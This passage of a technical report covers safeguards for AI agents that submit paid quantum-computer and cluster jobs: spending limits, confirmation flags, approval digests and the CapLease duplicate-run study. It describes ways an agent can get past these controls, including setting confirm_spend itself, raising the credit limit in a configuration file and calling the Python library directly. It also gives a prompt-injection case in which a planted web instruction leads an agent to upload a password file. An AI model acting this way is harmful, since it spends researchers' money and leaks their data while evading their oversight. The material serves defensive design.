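The server rejects any job estimated to cost more than 10 credits, unless the user has changed that limit. Free jobs, which currently include those run on the platform's simulators, go ahead. A job on the Public plan also goes ahead if promotional credits cover its whole cost. Any job that would use purchased credits needs the setting confirm_spend=true in the agent's call.

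| Request | Server's decision | Credits used |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 0 | Allows it | None |
| Cost 4, Public plan, 6 promotional credits left | Allows it without confirmation | 4 promotional |
| Cost 4, Public plan, 2 promotional credits left | Allows it only with confirm_spend=true | 2 promotional and 2 purchased |
| Cost 4, Private plan | Allows it only with confirm_spend=true | 4 purchased |
| Cost 12 | Rejects it, even with confirm_spend=true | None |

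The third row shows a split because Open Quantum uses up promotional credits first on the Public plan (*Credits*).

If an agent submits the second request twice in a row, the repeat should need confirmation, because only 2 promotional credits remain. If the agent sends both at the same moment, the server may check each one against the original 6 credits and allow both. The platform would then take 2 purchased credits for the second job without confirmation. Reserving the first job's credits before checking the repeat would prevent this.

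The rules depend on the price and the type of credit, but a researcher may care more about whether the work stays confidential. The Private plan keeps circuits and results confidential, while jobs on the Public plan contribute aggregated, anonymized data to the network that runs them. The server defaults to the Public plan unless the agent chooses otherwise, and jobs paid for with promotional credits on that plan need no confirmation. An agent could therefore run an unpublished circuit on the Public plan without anyone having chosen that plan. Open Quantum offers to enforce private execution only for enterprise customers.

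### A confirmation that the agent fills in

The model itself sets confirm_spend to true. It may do this because the researcher has read the quote and agreed, or because the server's preview showed that the purchase needs the setting. The server receives the same value in both cases, so the value doesn't show whether the researcher agreed.

The setting still has some use, because an agent that hasn't considered the cost will have its first attempt refused, and a well-behaved one will then ask the researcher. But an agent that is just trying to finish its task can add the setting and call the tool again.

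The confirmation proves human consent only if the client program that runs the agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, asks a person. *Threshold based HITL in MCP*, a blog post on human approval, says that under the protocol, clients should show a prompt before sensitive operations and let users refuse a tool call. This is a recommendation that the client's developer can choose whether to follow, and many clients let users turn prompts off.

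A researcher could configure the client to allow prepare_job freely and to ask before every submit_job, but the approval prompt might not show the price. A call that submits a prepared job identifies it by its ID, and the price is in the server's earlier reply. If the client displays only the call, the researcher has to scroll up to find the price, and there won't be one if the agent skipped the quote.

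A server can also send the question directly to the user, which the Model Context Protocol calls elicitation. According to a copy of the protocol's specification, the client must make clear which server sent the request and offer ways to decline or cancel. The answer then comes from the person rather than the model, unless the client answers automatically.

*qnexus-mcp*, a volunteer-built server for hardware company Quantinuum's quantum cloud, has a stricter design than Open Quantum's. It starts in read-only mode with a spending limit of zero. The user must enable spending through launch options that the agent cannot set. A person must then confirm each purchase, including its exact target and cost, through the protocol. The server also accepts at most six circuits a minute by default. The project is at an early stage, and its single maintainer is the only source for how well these controls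 work. The only source for Open Quantum's rules is likewise the company's own documentation, which reports no tests of them.

### Three jobs of nine credits

Suppose an agent submits a job that costs 9 credits and waits for the result. The server's waiting tool stops after 10 minutes by default and returns the job's current status. Queues for quantum computers are often longer than that, so the job is probably still waiting. If the agent mistakes this for a failure, it may submit the same job again, and then once more:

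3 jobs × 9 credits = 27 credits

Each job is below the 10-credit limit, and the server's documented rules include no running total. Two limits on the account might still stop the agent. The platform refuses a job when the account has too few credits, and it allows each organization at most 10 active Public jobs or 100 active Private jobs, according to Open Quantum's *Job Submission*. Three jobs are well within the limit on active jobs, so they all go ahead if the account holds at least 27 credits.

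On the Public plan, a new account's 50 promotional credits would pay for five such jobs, and nobody has to confirm them. The sixth would need purchased credits. With a large enough purchased balance, an agent that sets confirm_spend each time could have 100 Private jobs active at once, together costing up to 1,000 credits, and could submit more as those finish.

Cancelling the duplicates may not work either. A pending job cancels immediately, but one already in the hardware provider's queue stays there until the provider confirms that it never started. The platform refunds failed jobs, but a duplicate that runs successfully costs as much as the original.

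The credit balance is the best protection against this loop. The platform deducts credits before it sends a job to the hardware, so the balance is a hard cap on spending, without the delay of a cloud bill. A laboratory could create a separate organization for its agent and buy it only 20 credits, so that the third job would not run. It should leave Auto Refill off, because that tops up the balance automatically, as the recharges on dev112's OpenAI account did.

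The agent's key should also belong to a user who is only in that organization, because an agent can name any of the user's organizations in its call. If neither the call nor the server's settings specify an organization, the server charges the first one on the user's list. Open Quantum advertises organization-wide spending controls only under its Enterprise plan.

### Who can raise the limit

The 10-credit limit is an environment variable, a setting that the server reads from the computer it runs on. Most users would set it in the client's configuration file, next to the key. Anyone who can edit this file can raise the limit to 1,000 credits and restart the server. On a laptop, that includes the researcher, and also the agent if it has permission to edit files there.

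An agent that has a command line and can read the key could bypass the 10-credit limit without changing it. Only the MCP server applies the limit and the confirmation rule. Installing the server also installs Open Quantum's Python library, whose submission function approves the quote automatically unless the caller turns this off. The agent could therefore write a few lines of Python to buy the 12-credit job that the server refused.

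Like hpcrun, the server restricts an agent only if the agent uses it. The solution is again a separate user account, which here must own the key and the configuration file. The platform itself enforces the credit balance and the cap on active jobs, so those limits apply whether or not the agent uses the server.

qBraid's *Open Quantum* explains that users of qBraid, another quantum platform, can link their Open Quantum account and pay for jobs with its credits. An agent with access to a linked qBraid account may therefore be able to spend those credits without calling Open Quantum's server.

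### Files sent before anyone approves

Preparing a job costs nothing, but it sends data to Open Quantum. The agent can supply a circuit as text or give the path of a file on the user's computer. If it gives a path, the server reads the file and uploads it. The platform receives the file's contents before it checks whether they contain a valid circuit.

Suppose an agent reads a web page with a planted instruction to "prepare the circuit" in a file that actually holds the user's passwords. The agent calls prepare_job with that file's path. The platform rejects the file as an invalid circuit, but only after receiving the passwords. Open Quantum's *Job Lifecycle* allows circuit files of up to 10 MB, which is enough to hold many passwords. None of the spending rules apply because the agent has spent no credits.

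The file goes to Open Quantum, not to whoever planted the instruction, which limits the harm. An attacker would still need to get the file from Open Quantum or the user's account. But a hospital's patient data or a company's unpublished design shouldn't go to an outside firm by accident, even a trustworthy one.

Open Quantum warns users about this risk. It recommends sending circuits as text and giving the server access to as few files as possible. Sending circuits as text helps because the agent can send only text it already has, although an agent that can read the password file could still paste in its contents. Limiting the server's access protects files that the agent cannot open either.

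The server could also check the file before uploading it. Circuits in OpenQASM, the platform's default language, start with a line naming the language and its version. Refusing files without this line would block a password file but not a confidential circuit. For confidential work, the client should also ask for approval before calling prepare_job. Simulating a circuit on the researcher's own computer can find some mistakes without sending the circuit anywhere.

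### Spending controls at Amazon Braket and IBM Quantum

Amazon Braket, AWS's quantum service, has a cumulative limit that would have stopped the three duplicate jobs. AWS introduced it in November 2025, as AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) announced. The limit is optional and applies to one quantum computer at a time. AWS's *Cost tracking and saving* gives the rule for what remains:

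remaining budget = limit − current spending − estimated cost of unfinished jobs

If a user sets a $20 limit and an agent submits three jobs estimated at $9 each, the first two leave $2 in the budget. Braket refuses to create the third, even if neither of the others has run yet, because it reserves the estimated cost of each job. Trenev, Dwivedi and Mohammad explain in *Amazon Braket Introduces Spending Limits for Quantum Processing Units* that if a job completes fewer shots than the user requested, Braket returns the unused part of the reservation to the budget.

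A spending check can fail if it leaves out the cost of the next job. AWS's documentation also includes a short program meant to keep spending on a quantum computer to $1. Before each run, the program checks only that the total so far is below $1. Each run costs $0.48, so after two runs the total is $0.96, and the program starts a third and finishes at $1.44. Braket's spending limit would have rejected the third run.

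An agent that reaches its limit on one quantum computer could continue on another that has no limit. The limit also excludes simulators, notebooks, reserved machine time and the ordinary servers that run alongside some quantum jobs. It does not count jobs that were already in the queue when the user created it. A single command deletes the limit, so the agent's AWS key should not have permission to use that command.

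IBM's limit works differently because IBM charges for the time a job uses on the quantum computer. IBM's *Manage cost on the Pay-As-You-Go Plan* describes an optional limit on total spending in a project's instance (its separate workspace on the service) since the instance was created. Only administrators and owners can edit the limit. When the use reported for a running job takes the total past the limit, IBM stops the instance's running jobs and starts no new ones.

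But jobs report their use only periodically, so a job may run past the limit or even finish, and IBM charges for the extra time. The service cancels any job after three hours on the quantum computer. According to IBM, a user can set a shorter maximum, but this setting is part of the job, so an agent that writes the job also chooses its maximum. An administrator who wants a firm limit would have to check the setting before the job is submitted.

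| Control | What it limits | Who can set it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Quantum's MCP server | Cost of each job | Anyone who can edit the server's settings | Blocks the job before it starts |
| Amazon Braket spending limit | Total cost on one quantum computer | Anyone with the AWS permission | Blocks the job before it starts |
| AWS Budgets alert | Total cost across AWS services | The AWS customer | Reports |
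| IBM cost limit | Total cost of one instance | Administrators and owners | Stops running jobs and blocks new ones, sometimes late |
| IBM spending notification | Cost of an account or service | The IBM customer | Reports, sometimes days late |

How well a reservation limits spending depends on the accuracy of the cost estimate. Open Quantum and Braket charge a fixed price per shot, so they can calculate a job's maximum cost exactly. Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers, also reserves credits when a user submits a job, but adjusts the charge to the actual cost afterwards. If the job costs more than the estimate, Pasqal takes whatever credits remain and records the rest as a deficit. An agent that underestimates the cost of its jobs could therefore leave a project in debt, even though each job passed the check.

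## Simulation before submission to quantum hardware

Before an agent pays for time on a quantum computer, it can test its circuit on a simulator, an ordinary program that calculates what the circuit should do. This catches some mistakes cheaply. But a circuit that works in simulation can still fail on the physical machine (the QPU) or produce results that the agent misreads.

### From a simulator to a shared machine

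In *A Model Context Protocol Server for Quantum Execution in Hybrid Quantum-HPC Environments*, Shiraishi, Hamamura and colleagues (2026) had an agent run a three-qubit circuit on a GPU simulator at ABCI-Q, a Japanese supercomputer for quantum research. The circuit should give 000 half the time and 111 the other half. Of 2,000 shots, 996 gave 000 and 1,004 gave 111.

The agent also sent the circuit to a Quantinuum emulator, which imitates the noise of one of the company's machines. Of 100 shots, 42 gave 000, 57 gave 111 and one gave 110, which a perfect machine would never produce. Only the 110 is clear evidence of noise. Shiraishi and colleagues also attribute the uneven split between 000 and 111 to noise, but chance alone typically shifts such a count by about 5 in 100 shots.

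A physical QPU differs from a simulator in several more ways:

| | Simulator on the researcher's computer | Shared QPU |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | None for each run | Per shot or per second of machine time |
| Wait | Starts immediately | Depends on the queue and on outages |
| Device | Stays as the researcher set it | Drifts between calibrations |
| Noise | None, or whatever the model includes | Real, and only partly known |
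| Other users | Not affected | Wait while the job runs |

A calibration measures a machine's current settings and error rates. These drift, so the same circuit can give good results in the morning and poor ones in the evening.

### The memory a simulation needs

Simulation has its own costs. The most direct method stores the full state vector, which has one complex number, called an amplitude, for each possible pattern of zeros and ones. There are 2^n patterns for n qubits, and an amplitude usually takes 16 bytes:

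memory = 16 × 2^n bytes

| Qubits | Memory for the state vector |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16 MiB |
| 30 | 16 GiB |
| 32 | 64 GiB |
| 33 | 128 GiB |
| 40 | 16 TiB |

A GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold the full state vector of 32 qubits but not 33. Storing each amplitude in 8 bytes instead of 16 makes room for only one more qubit.

Simulation time grows as fast as memory use, roughly doubling with each added qubit. In *HPC-vQPU*, Liu, Elahi and Varetto (2026) timed simulations of random circuits on GPUs at the Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre in Australia. A run took 1.32 seconds at 28 qubits and 23.77 seconds at 32. If the time doubled with each further qubit, a 40-qubit circuit would take about 1.7 hours, assuming the machine had enough memory.

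Simulating a circuit with noise takes even more memory or time. An exact description of a noisy state, called a density matrix, has 4^n entries for n qubits, so 15 noisy qubits need the same 16 GiB as 30 noiseless ones. A program can save memory by simulating the circuit many times with random errors, but this takes longer.

A large simulation is therefore also a costly job, and on a cluster it needs its own check before it runs. The checker can easily use the formula to compare the memory required with the memory requested. In *A Protocol-Guided LLM Agent for Quantum Program Synthesis and Execution* (2026), an evaluator checks a circuit's qubits and operations against limits before simulating it. If the circuit fails, the agent receives a structured error and can try again, up to five submissions in total.

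### One pulse sequence for emulation and hardware

Pasqal has used an AI agent, Claude Code, to take experiments from a published paper, emulate them, and then run them on its own quantum processing units (QPUs). *Lowering the implementation barrier of neutral-atom quantum computing with agentic workflows* (Dalyac, Dauphin and colleagues, 2026) describes the workflow. These QPUs hold individual atoms at chosen positions and drive them all with a laser. A program consists of the positions and a pulse sequence, which sets the laser's strength and frequency over time.

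The agent works through a series of skills:

1. It turns the paper into a specification file with the physical parameters, the quantities to measure and the constraints.
2. It writes code that builds the pulse sequence from this file.
3. It emulates the sequence without noise to get a reference prediction.
4. It fetches the QPU's current noise model from Pasqal's cloud and emulates the sequence again, 40 times with random errors. The spread of these results, widened to allow for calibration errors, gives the range in which the hardware results should fall.
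5. It can run a short calibration, and then submits the sequence to the QPU.
6. It compares the measurements with both predictions.

The emulation and submission skills both get the sequence from the same function, build_sequence, so any correction to the specification applies to both the emulated version and the hardware version.

This does not guarantee that the QPU runs what the agent emulated. The agent could edit the specification after the emulation, and the calibration in step 5 can adjust the experiment's parameters. A checker could compare a digest of the finished sequence at emulation with one at submission. If they differed, it could accept calibration adjustments within a range the researcher had set and send anything else back to emulation. The calibration presumably also uses machine time, so a budget check should come before it.

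Some requests fail before emulation. In the first experiment, the researchers deliberately asked for a pattern that their QPU in Canada, FC1, could not produce, in which every third atom is excited. The agent compared the paper's method with FC1's current specification and found that it would have to drive the atoms at only 0.087 MHz:

1 ÷ 0.087 MHz ≈ 11.5 microseconds per cycle

FC1 allows sequences of up to 6 microseconds, which is too short for one cycle. The researchers then redirected the agent to a simpler pattern in which every second atom is excited. In the noisy emulation, this pattern reached 71 percent of its ideal strength, which suggested that the pattern would also appear on the hardware. The agent ran it with 56 atoms on FC1 and 96 on a second QPU in Saudi Arabia, and both results matched a 2019 experiment to within statistical error.

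A full state vector for 56 atoms would need 2^60 bytes, or about a million TiB. Pasqal's emulator stores a compressed form of the state, which works best when the atoms are not too strongly entangled. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) lists circuit size and the simulator's assumptions as the two main limits on designing circuits with a simulator. Pasqal's second experiment used arrays of 49 and 100 atoms on FC1, but the published comparison includes an emulation only for the smaller array.

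### Mistakes that emulation did not catch

Some problems appear only when the agent uses the real service. During the first experiment, one QPU was paused and some jobs failed, and the agent had to recover from both. Pasqal's cloud also rejects jobs that use too few of the atom positions prepared for them. The agent learned this rule from documentation because its software did not show the limit.

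Two more serious mistakes would not have caused a job to fail. In the second experiment, the agent was looking for a regular pattern with a third of the atoms excited. One of the two quantities it chose to measure was the average level of excitation, which is the same whether the excited atoms form the pattern or are scattered at random. An emulation could predict this average perfectly, and the QPU could confirm it, even if the pattern did not exist. The researchers noticed the problem, and the experiment took 43 exchanges with the agent, compared with three messages for the first.

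In the third experiment, the agent colored graphs, assigning colors to points so that no two connected points share a color. Many valid results seemed to break this rule because the agent's program had matched the measured bits to the wrong atoms. The agent blamed a physical fault in the QPU, but a researcher found the error by checking the raw data against the graph.

A noiseless emulation could probably have exposed this bug, if the emulator returns bits in the same order as the QPU. The agent would need to test a small, asymmetric graph with a known answer, because the result for a symmetric graph can look correct even when the labels are mixed up. Dalyac and colleagues do not mention such a test. The best safeguard against the wrong measurement is for someone who knows what the experiment is meant to show to read the specification before the agent uses any machine time.

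### Whether a person has to approve the submission

The workflow lets a researcher inspect, change or approve the specification before anything runs. Dalyac and colleagues also say comparing the two emulations helps the researcher decide whether to submit. But they describe no code that holds the submission until a person approves it. In the first experiment, the prompt told the agent to "propose a QPU submission plan" if the emulation succeeded, but this instruction is only an advisory check.

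Dalyac and colleagues state that no experiment reaches the QPU without emulation, but they do not describe a mechanism that would refuse an experiment that skipped it. The agent had jobs on a QPU in under an hour, then ran campaigns lasting several hours by itself. A rule in Claude Code could require approval for each use of the submission skill, but the agent could bypass this rule with Pasqal's Python library, just as an agent can bypass Open Quantum's spending rules.

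Approving every job separately would have been impractical in the third experiment. The agent colored each graph in rounds, and the result of one round determined which atoms it used in the next, so most of the jobs did not exist when the first one started. It kept up to three candidate colorings at a time and used 200 shots for each. If a graph takes five rounds:

3 candidates × 200 shots × 5 rounds = 3,000 shots per graph

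The 75 graphs in the experiment could then use up to 225,000 shots. A researcher could approve the program once and cap the rounds and shots for each graph, as with retries of a cluster job.

### A verifier between an agent and a diamond sensor

In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments*, Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues at MIT (2026) put an enforced check between their agent and the hardware. The agent operates a quantum sensor, not a quantum computer. The sensor is a tiny defect in a diamond, and its response to microwaves reveals nearby magnetic fields. The agent chooses the measurements but has no access to the instrument drivers, the software that controls the lasers and microwave sources.

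When the agent requests a measurement, a verifier made of ordinary code checks three things:

- No other job is queued or running.
- Every number in the request lies within its allowed range.
- The request satisfies the hardware's safety rules.

If the request passes, a job file goes into a shared folder, where a separate computer picks it up and runs it. The agent can design new measurement sequences, but these go through the same checks. It can also read the control code, but a person has to approve any change to it.

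The safety rules are needed as well as the ranges because two values that are each acceptable alone can be dangerous together. For example, a microwave source might tolerate full power for a short pulse and low power for a long one, but overheat at full power for a long pulse.

According to the paper's description of its methods, software on the agent's side writes the job file once the verifier has accepted a request, but the overview diagram puts verification on the computer that runs the experiment. The difference matters because the agent can also run Python scripts. If only the agent's computer checked requests, a script with write access to the job folder could add an unchecked file. Checking each file again when the experiment computer picks it up would prevent this.

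Isogawa and colleagues report three experiments, which lasted 18.9, 6.3 and 22.2 hours. They do not say how many requests the verifier received or rejected, so the experiments show that an agent can do useful work while such a verifier checks its requests, but not how often the verifier stopped a harmful request or blocked a reasonable one.

Some measurements that the verifier accepted were still wasted. In all three experiments, the agent's first attempt to find the defect's resonance (the microwave frequency at which it responds) gave no useful data. The agent then repeated the measurement or searched for another defect. In one experiment, it also made several measurements at a microwave frequency that was probably slightly off, and it considered this possibility only after a person suggested it. The verifier accepted these measurements because the frequency was within the allowed range.

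The rule about other jobs would stop an agent from submitting a second copy while the first was still waiting. Like Slurm's limits on simultaneous jobs, it does not limit total use, so a shared instrument would also need a cap on total hours.

The laboratory uses prediction much as Pasqal does. Under its instructions, the agent should estimate the signal and the noise before each request, and write down in advance how it will interpret the result. This step is advisory because none of the verifier's three checks covers the estimate.

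A separate test gives some evidence that such estimates help. Isogawa and colleagues gave language models 96 stored measurements, 72 of which contained no resonance, and asked whether each contained one. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, wrongly reported a resonance in 53 percent of its judgements on those 72. Giving it basic facts about the equipment reduced this to 6.5 percent, and also requiring it to calculate the expected signal reduced it to 0.5 percent. Most of the improvement came from the facts. The test covered only how models interpret data after a measurement, not whether they request better measurements.

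### A device that changes while the job waits

A check against a device's specification can be out of date by the time the job runs, so the HPC-vQPU service at Pawsey checks in two stages. It uses GPUs to simulate a particular QPU, based on a description of which qubits work, which pairs are connected, which operations the device supports and how often each one fails.

In the first stage, when a user submits a circuit, the service checks that every qubit in it is online, that the device supports every operation, and that every two-qubit operation uses a connected pair. These checks are quick and need no GPU, so users learn immediately if a circuit can't run. A circuit that passes then waits until a program on the cluster's login machine claims it.

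The second stage happens when a program claims the task. In a single step, the service records that program as the task's owner and attaches a snapshot, a fixed copy of the current device description. The job uses this copy even if the description changes again before the job runs.

Suppose a circuit uses qubits 4 and 5 and passes the first check at 10:00. At 10:30, the operators take qubit 5 out of service, and at 11:00 the cluster claims the task. The first check was correct at 10:00, but the circuit no longer fits the device. The snapshot shows qubit 5 as offline, so another check on the compute machine can find the conflict before the simulation starts.

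Liu, Elahi and Varetto tested the binding with eight tasks on a simulated copy of Fez, one of IBM's QPUs. When they submitted the tasks, the description included Fez's measured noise. About 1.2 seconds later, before the cluster had claimed any task, they set all the noise to zero. All eight tasks gave perfect results, whereas about 3.5 percent of the results had been wrong in an earlier test with the noise included. The tasks had therefore used the new description rather than the one from submission.

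The change affected only the noise, so the test doesn't show how the service handles a circuit that has become impossible to run. The test also compared simulations only with each other, not with IBM's machine. The noise model is simplified. For example, it uses one error rate both for misreading 0 as 1 and for misreading 1 as 0.

The service ran all eight tasks on the changed device without asking the user. This change was an improvement, but error rates can also rise. A researcher might approve a paid job because the error rate is 1 percent, but the rate might be 5 percent by the time the job reaches the front of the queue. A snapshot records the new rate but does not compare it with the one the researcher saw. A checker for paid hardware should record both rates and hold the job if the rate has risen by more than an agreed amount.

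A snapshot can't hold a physical QPU in the state it records. A task at Pawsey may still wait for a GPU after it is claimed, but the delay is harmless because the simulator can reproduce the device as it was an hour ago. A real machine keeps drifting, so the last check has to come as close to the run as possible. Pasqal's optional calibration before submission helps, although the job may still wait in the queue afterward.

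### Agents that choose between a simulator and hardware

The MCP server at ABCI-Q is designed to let the agent choose which machine runs a job. A user describes a task in plain language, and the model writes the circuit, chooses a GPU simulator or quantum hardware, and submits the job. Shiraishi and colleagues describe no budget check or approval step between the choice and the submission. The choice affects the price, the queue and who receives the circuit, so a wrong one could spend money and send unpublished work to an outside company.

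The server has one tool for the GPU simulator and another for Quantinuum. The Quantinuum tool takes the device name as an option. Quantinuum calls its emulator H2-1E and the machine it emulates H2-1, so leaving out the E could turn a simulation into a hardware job. A checker that looked only at which tool the agent called would miss the difference.

The published tests do not show how well the agent chooses a tool. They used only the GPU simulator and Quantinuum's emulator, and the prompts that Shiraishi and colleagues reproduce tell the agent which tool to use. The agent wrote a correct three-qubit circuit in all eight of its runs, though two failed only because the model formatted its output wrongly. The runs on Quantinuum's emulator included a retry after an error. A retry matters little on an emulator, but on a QPU it could mean paying for the same job twice.

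The simulator was only somewhat quicker overall. Simulating the three-qubit circuit took half a second, but the result came about 125 seconds after the request, mostly because the job had to wait for the cluster's scheduler and for its software to start. The run on Quantinuum's emulator took 192 seconds. An agent that chose by speed alone would therefore have little reason to avoid the outside service.

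A common interface can hide whether a job will run on a simulator or on quantum hardware. *Evaluating Verified Autonomy in Quantum Engineering* (2026) presents Quantum-Harbor, a test environment in which a simulator, a real QPU and a replay of recorded data are interchangeable. This is convenient for testing because the agent can work the same way with each. But the agent's request may then look the same whether or not it reaches a paid machine, so a checker would have to read the target from the environment's settings. Quantum-Harbor logs every job that runs on the simulator or the hardware, which helps later review but does not stop a job.

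*DeepUnfolding-Agent* (Nanayakkara and Pokhrel, 2026) uses a simulator by default, and users can reach IBM's hardware only through separate scripts that need their own credentials. Its controller, which is not a language model, adjusts settings such as the number of shots while an experiment runs.

The controller changes an out-of-range setting to the nearest allowed value, whereas the other systems refuse it. In a test, it cut the number of shots from 9,000 to 4,096 and the circuit depth (the number of successive layers of operations) from 20 to 8. The reduction in shots saves money but increases the random error by about 48 percent, since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of shots. A shallower circuit may compute something else, and an earlier simulation of the original would no longer apply. If a person has already approved the job, a checker should deny or hold it rather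 than change it.

Nanayakkara and Pokhrel also ran a one-qubit, 128-shot job on an IBM QPU to confirm that the connection worked. Running the real circuit for 128 shots would be a useful step between simulation and a full submission. That is about 1.4 percent of a 9,000-shot job, and it could reveal an offline device or a large rise in errors before the agent pays for the rest.

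## Tying an approval to one job and one charge

A researcher who approves a paid run after seeing a good simulation can still be charged for a run they didn't approve. The program may change between the approval and the run, or the agent may submit the approved job twice. To prevent this, an approval has to name exact files and allow a fixed number of runs, and the checker has to set money aside for each run.

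### Files that change after approval

Suppose an agent asks to run train.py on four GPUs. The researcher reads the file at 10:00 and approves. At 10:20 the agent fixes a bug and doubles the number of training passes. Slurm copied only the batch script at submission, so when the job starts at 10:40, it uses the edited train.py. The approval still matches the job because it identified the file only by name.

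The checker uses a digest to tie the approval to the file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, computes a 64-character digest from a file of any size, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. The checker records the digest when the researcher approves the job and computes it again before the run. If the two digests differ, it holds the job.

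A digest of train.py alone leaves several gaps:

| Part of the job | How it can change the run while train.py stays the same |
|---|---|
| Batch script | It requests eight GPUs instead of four |
| Other code files | train.py loads a settings file with a new number of passes |
| Container image | It holds a different version of a library |
| Input data | A larger dataset makes the run longer |
| Arguments and environment settings | The command asks for 100 passes instead of 10 |

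The checker can compute a digest for each part, write the digests in a list and compute a digest of the list. The list's digest changes whenever any part does. The method is slow for large datasets, since reading 2 TB at 1 GB per second takes about 33 minutes. A site could instead keep its datasets in a read-only folder and compute each digest once.

The agent could also change a file after the second comparison but before Slurm reads it. To prevent this, the checker can copy the files to a folder that the agent cannot write to, compute the digest of the copy and run the job from there. On most clusters the folder would have to belong to another account, because the agent works under the researcher's login.

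Zhang's runtime, Agent libOS, closes a similar gap for Git, the program that tracks changes to a project's files. Before an agent changes a project, it must supply a token that represents the project's state when the agent last read it. The runtime locks the project and compares the token with the current state immediately before making the change. If they don't match, it rejects the change.

Exact matching can be a nuisance because even correcting a typo in a comment changes the digest, so the researcher has to approve the job again. It also prevents an agent from repairing and resubmitting a failed job overnight. To allow this, the researcher could leave train.py out of the digest but keep the container, the data, the paying account and the maximum cost fixed. The agent could then put any code in train.py, so the researcher would have to rely on the cost limit and restrictions on the job's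 access to other systems to contain the damage.

A digest covers only what exists when the checker computes it. If the script downloads packages as it starts, the job may run software that nobody had seen at approval, unless the script also gives a digest for each package.

### Container tags and signed build records

A container image packages a program with the libraries it needs. People usually refer to an image by a tag, such as lab/train:v2, which is a label in the registry (the server that stores images). Anyone with permission to publish there can normally move the tag to a different image. If a researcher approves a job using lab/train:v2 on Monday, the job might download a different image under that tag on Tuesday.

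An image also has a digest, which the registry computes from a list of the image's contents. A request for that digest can return only that image or an error. The checker should therefore look up the tag once, show the researcher the result, and put the digest in the job request. However, the job will not get a security fix when the publisher moves the tag to a repaired image.

The digest doesn't show who made the image, but a signed build record can. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification now in version 1.2, describes a format for such a record. The service that builds the software signs a statement of which source code it used and how it built the result. A checker can verify the signature and confirm that the record refers to the same digest as the job request and that the source is the expected project.

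The attack on Codecov, which makes software-testing tools, shows what a build record adds to a digest. The attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded Codecov's program. A customer who had recorded the digest of the genuine file could have noticed the change, but a new customer would have recorded the digest of the malicious one. According to SLSA, a build record would have shown both customers that the file did not come from the expected source.

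A genuine record does not prove that a program is safe. SLSA does not cover code quality or producers who deliberately write malicious software, and an artifact's level does not depend on the levels of the packages it uses. An attacker who controls the build service may also get it to sign a bad build, though the specification's higher levels make this harder. A genuine record also has no bearing on cost, since an image that has one could still train on 64 GPUs for a month.

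A script just written on a laptop has no build record, which is the main difficulty for agents. A laboratory could require build records for container images and rely on digests for scripts. But if the agent can change the laboratory's source code, the build service will sign an image of whatever the agent wrote, so a second person should review changes before the service builds them.

### A lost reply and a second charge

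A digest identifies a program but doesn't count how often it runs, so it could not have stopped the DN42 agent's repeated deployments. A dropped connection can also cause duplicates, as it could with ASCEND, and single-use tokens do not prevent them. Suppose a researcher approves one training job that costs $40:

1. The checker gives the agent a token that works once.
2. The agent submits the job with the token. The provider accepts the job and starts it.
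3. The connection drops before the reply arrives, and the agent sees only a timeout.
4. The agent asks to submit the job again. The first token is used up, so the checker issues a second one.
5. The provider starts a second job, and the researcher pays $80.

Each token worked only once, and both jobs ran exactly the files the researcher approved. The mistake was issuing a second token for a single decision. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure semantic replay. Tiwari and Ray (2026), in *SQD-Agent*, save the identifiers of quantum jobs so that their agent can retrieve an interrupted run, but here the reply containing the identifier never arrived.

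Xu and colleagues designed a system called CapLease to prevent the second charge. It starts work after a separate check has decided that the action is allowed, and it keeps a permanent record of the user's decision. For the training job, the record would hold the following:

| Part of the record | What it contains | For the training job |
|---|---|---|
| Action identity | The user, the operation, its complete arguments and its target | The researcher, "submit", the job's digest and options, the GPU queue |
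| Execution context | Who may act, in which session and task, and under which versions of the rules | The agent's current session |
| Confirmation event | One decision by the user, tied to the action on the screen | The researcher's approval at 10:00 |
| Budget | How many times the action may run | 1 |

The budget is a number of runs, not an amount of money. The record also has an expiry time and its own number. The database allows only one record for each pair of action identity and confirmation event, which prevents the second token. The pair deliberately excludes the execution context, because otherwise an agent could get a second run by starting a new session.

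Each permitted run then goes through three states:

1. Issued: CapLease creates the record. If the agent asks again on the strength of the same confirmation, it gets the same record back.
2. Prepared: before anything reaches the provider, CapLease marks the run as taken. If several programs try this at once, only one succeeds. CapLease also computes a key for the run from the record's number, the run's number and the name of the tool.
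3. Committed: the provider has returned a receipt with the same key, and CapLease marks the run as finished business.

CapLease uses up the approval before the job is sent. If it waited for the receipt, a lost receipt would leave the approval open for another run.

If the reply is lost and the agent asks again, CapLease finds the run in the Prepared state and resends the request with the old key. If the provider already has a job with that key, it returns that job's number and charges nothing more. If the first request never reached the provider, the provider hasn't seen the key, so it starts the job now. The researcher pays $40 in both cases, and the agent doesn't need to know which one happened.

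This works only if the provider stores keys and treats a request with a repeated key as the same request. Otherwise, CapLease can still limit how many approvals it gives out, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee that the outside effect happens only once. AWS accepts such a key, called a client token, when a customer rents servers. On a Slurm cluster, a checker could put the key in the job's name and search the queue and the records of past jobs before resubmitting the job. It should wait a little before searching, because an early search could miss a submission that is still on its way.

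A researcher can also approve several runs at once. With a budget of 3, CapLease creates three slots, each with its own key, and an agent that hands the work to a helper has to give up part of its own budget. Approving several runs suits a job that might crash because of a faulty machine, but not one that the agent has to repair, since a repaired script has a new digest and therefore a new action identity. The researcher can withdraw an approval until the run is Prepared, but after that they have to cancel the job with the provider.

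### How often agents repeat an uncertain action

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents would cause this problem. They gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, messages and changes to stored data. Each action ended in one of four kinds of uncertainty, and the team ran every combination three times:

3 families × 282 actions × 4 outcomes × 3 runs = 10,152 runs

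| What happened to the first attempt | Agents that proposed the same action again |
|---|---|
| The acknowledgement was lost | 58 percent |
| The call timed out | 46 percent |
| The result was ambiguous | 31 percent |
| The work was handed over or restarted | 24 percent |
| All runs | 39.8 percent |

The rates for the three model families ranged from 36 to 44 percent, so the behavior is not limited to one model. A checker that tracked only tokens would have issued a new token for each of the 4,036 repeated proposals, while CapLease issued none.

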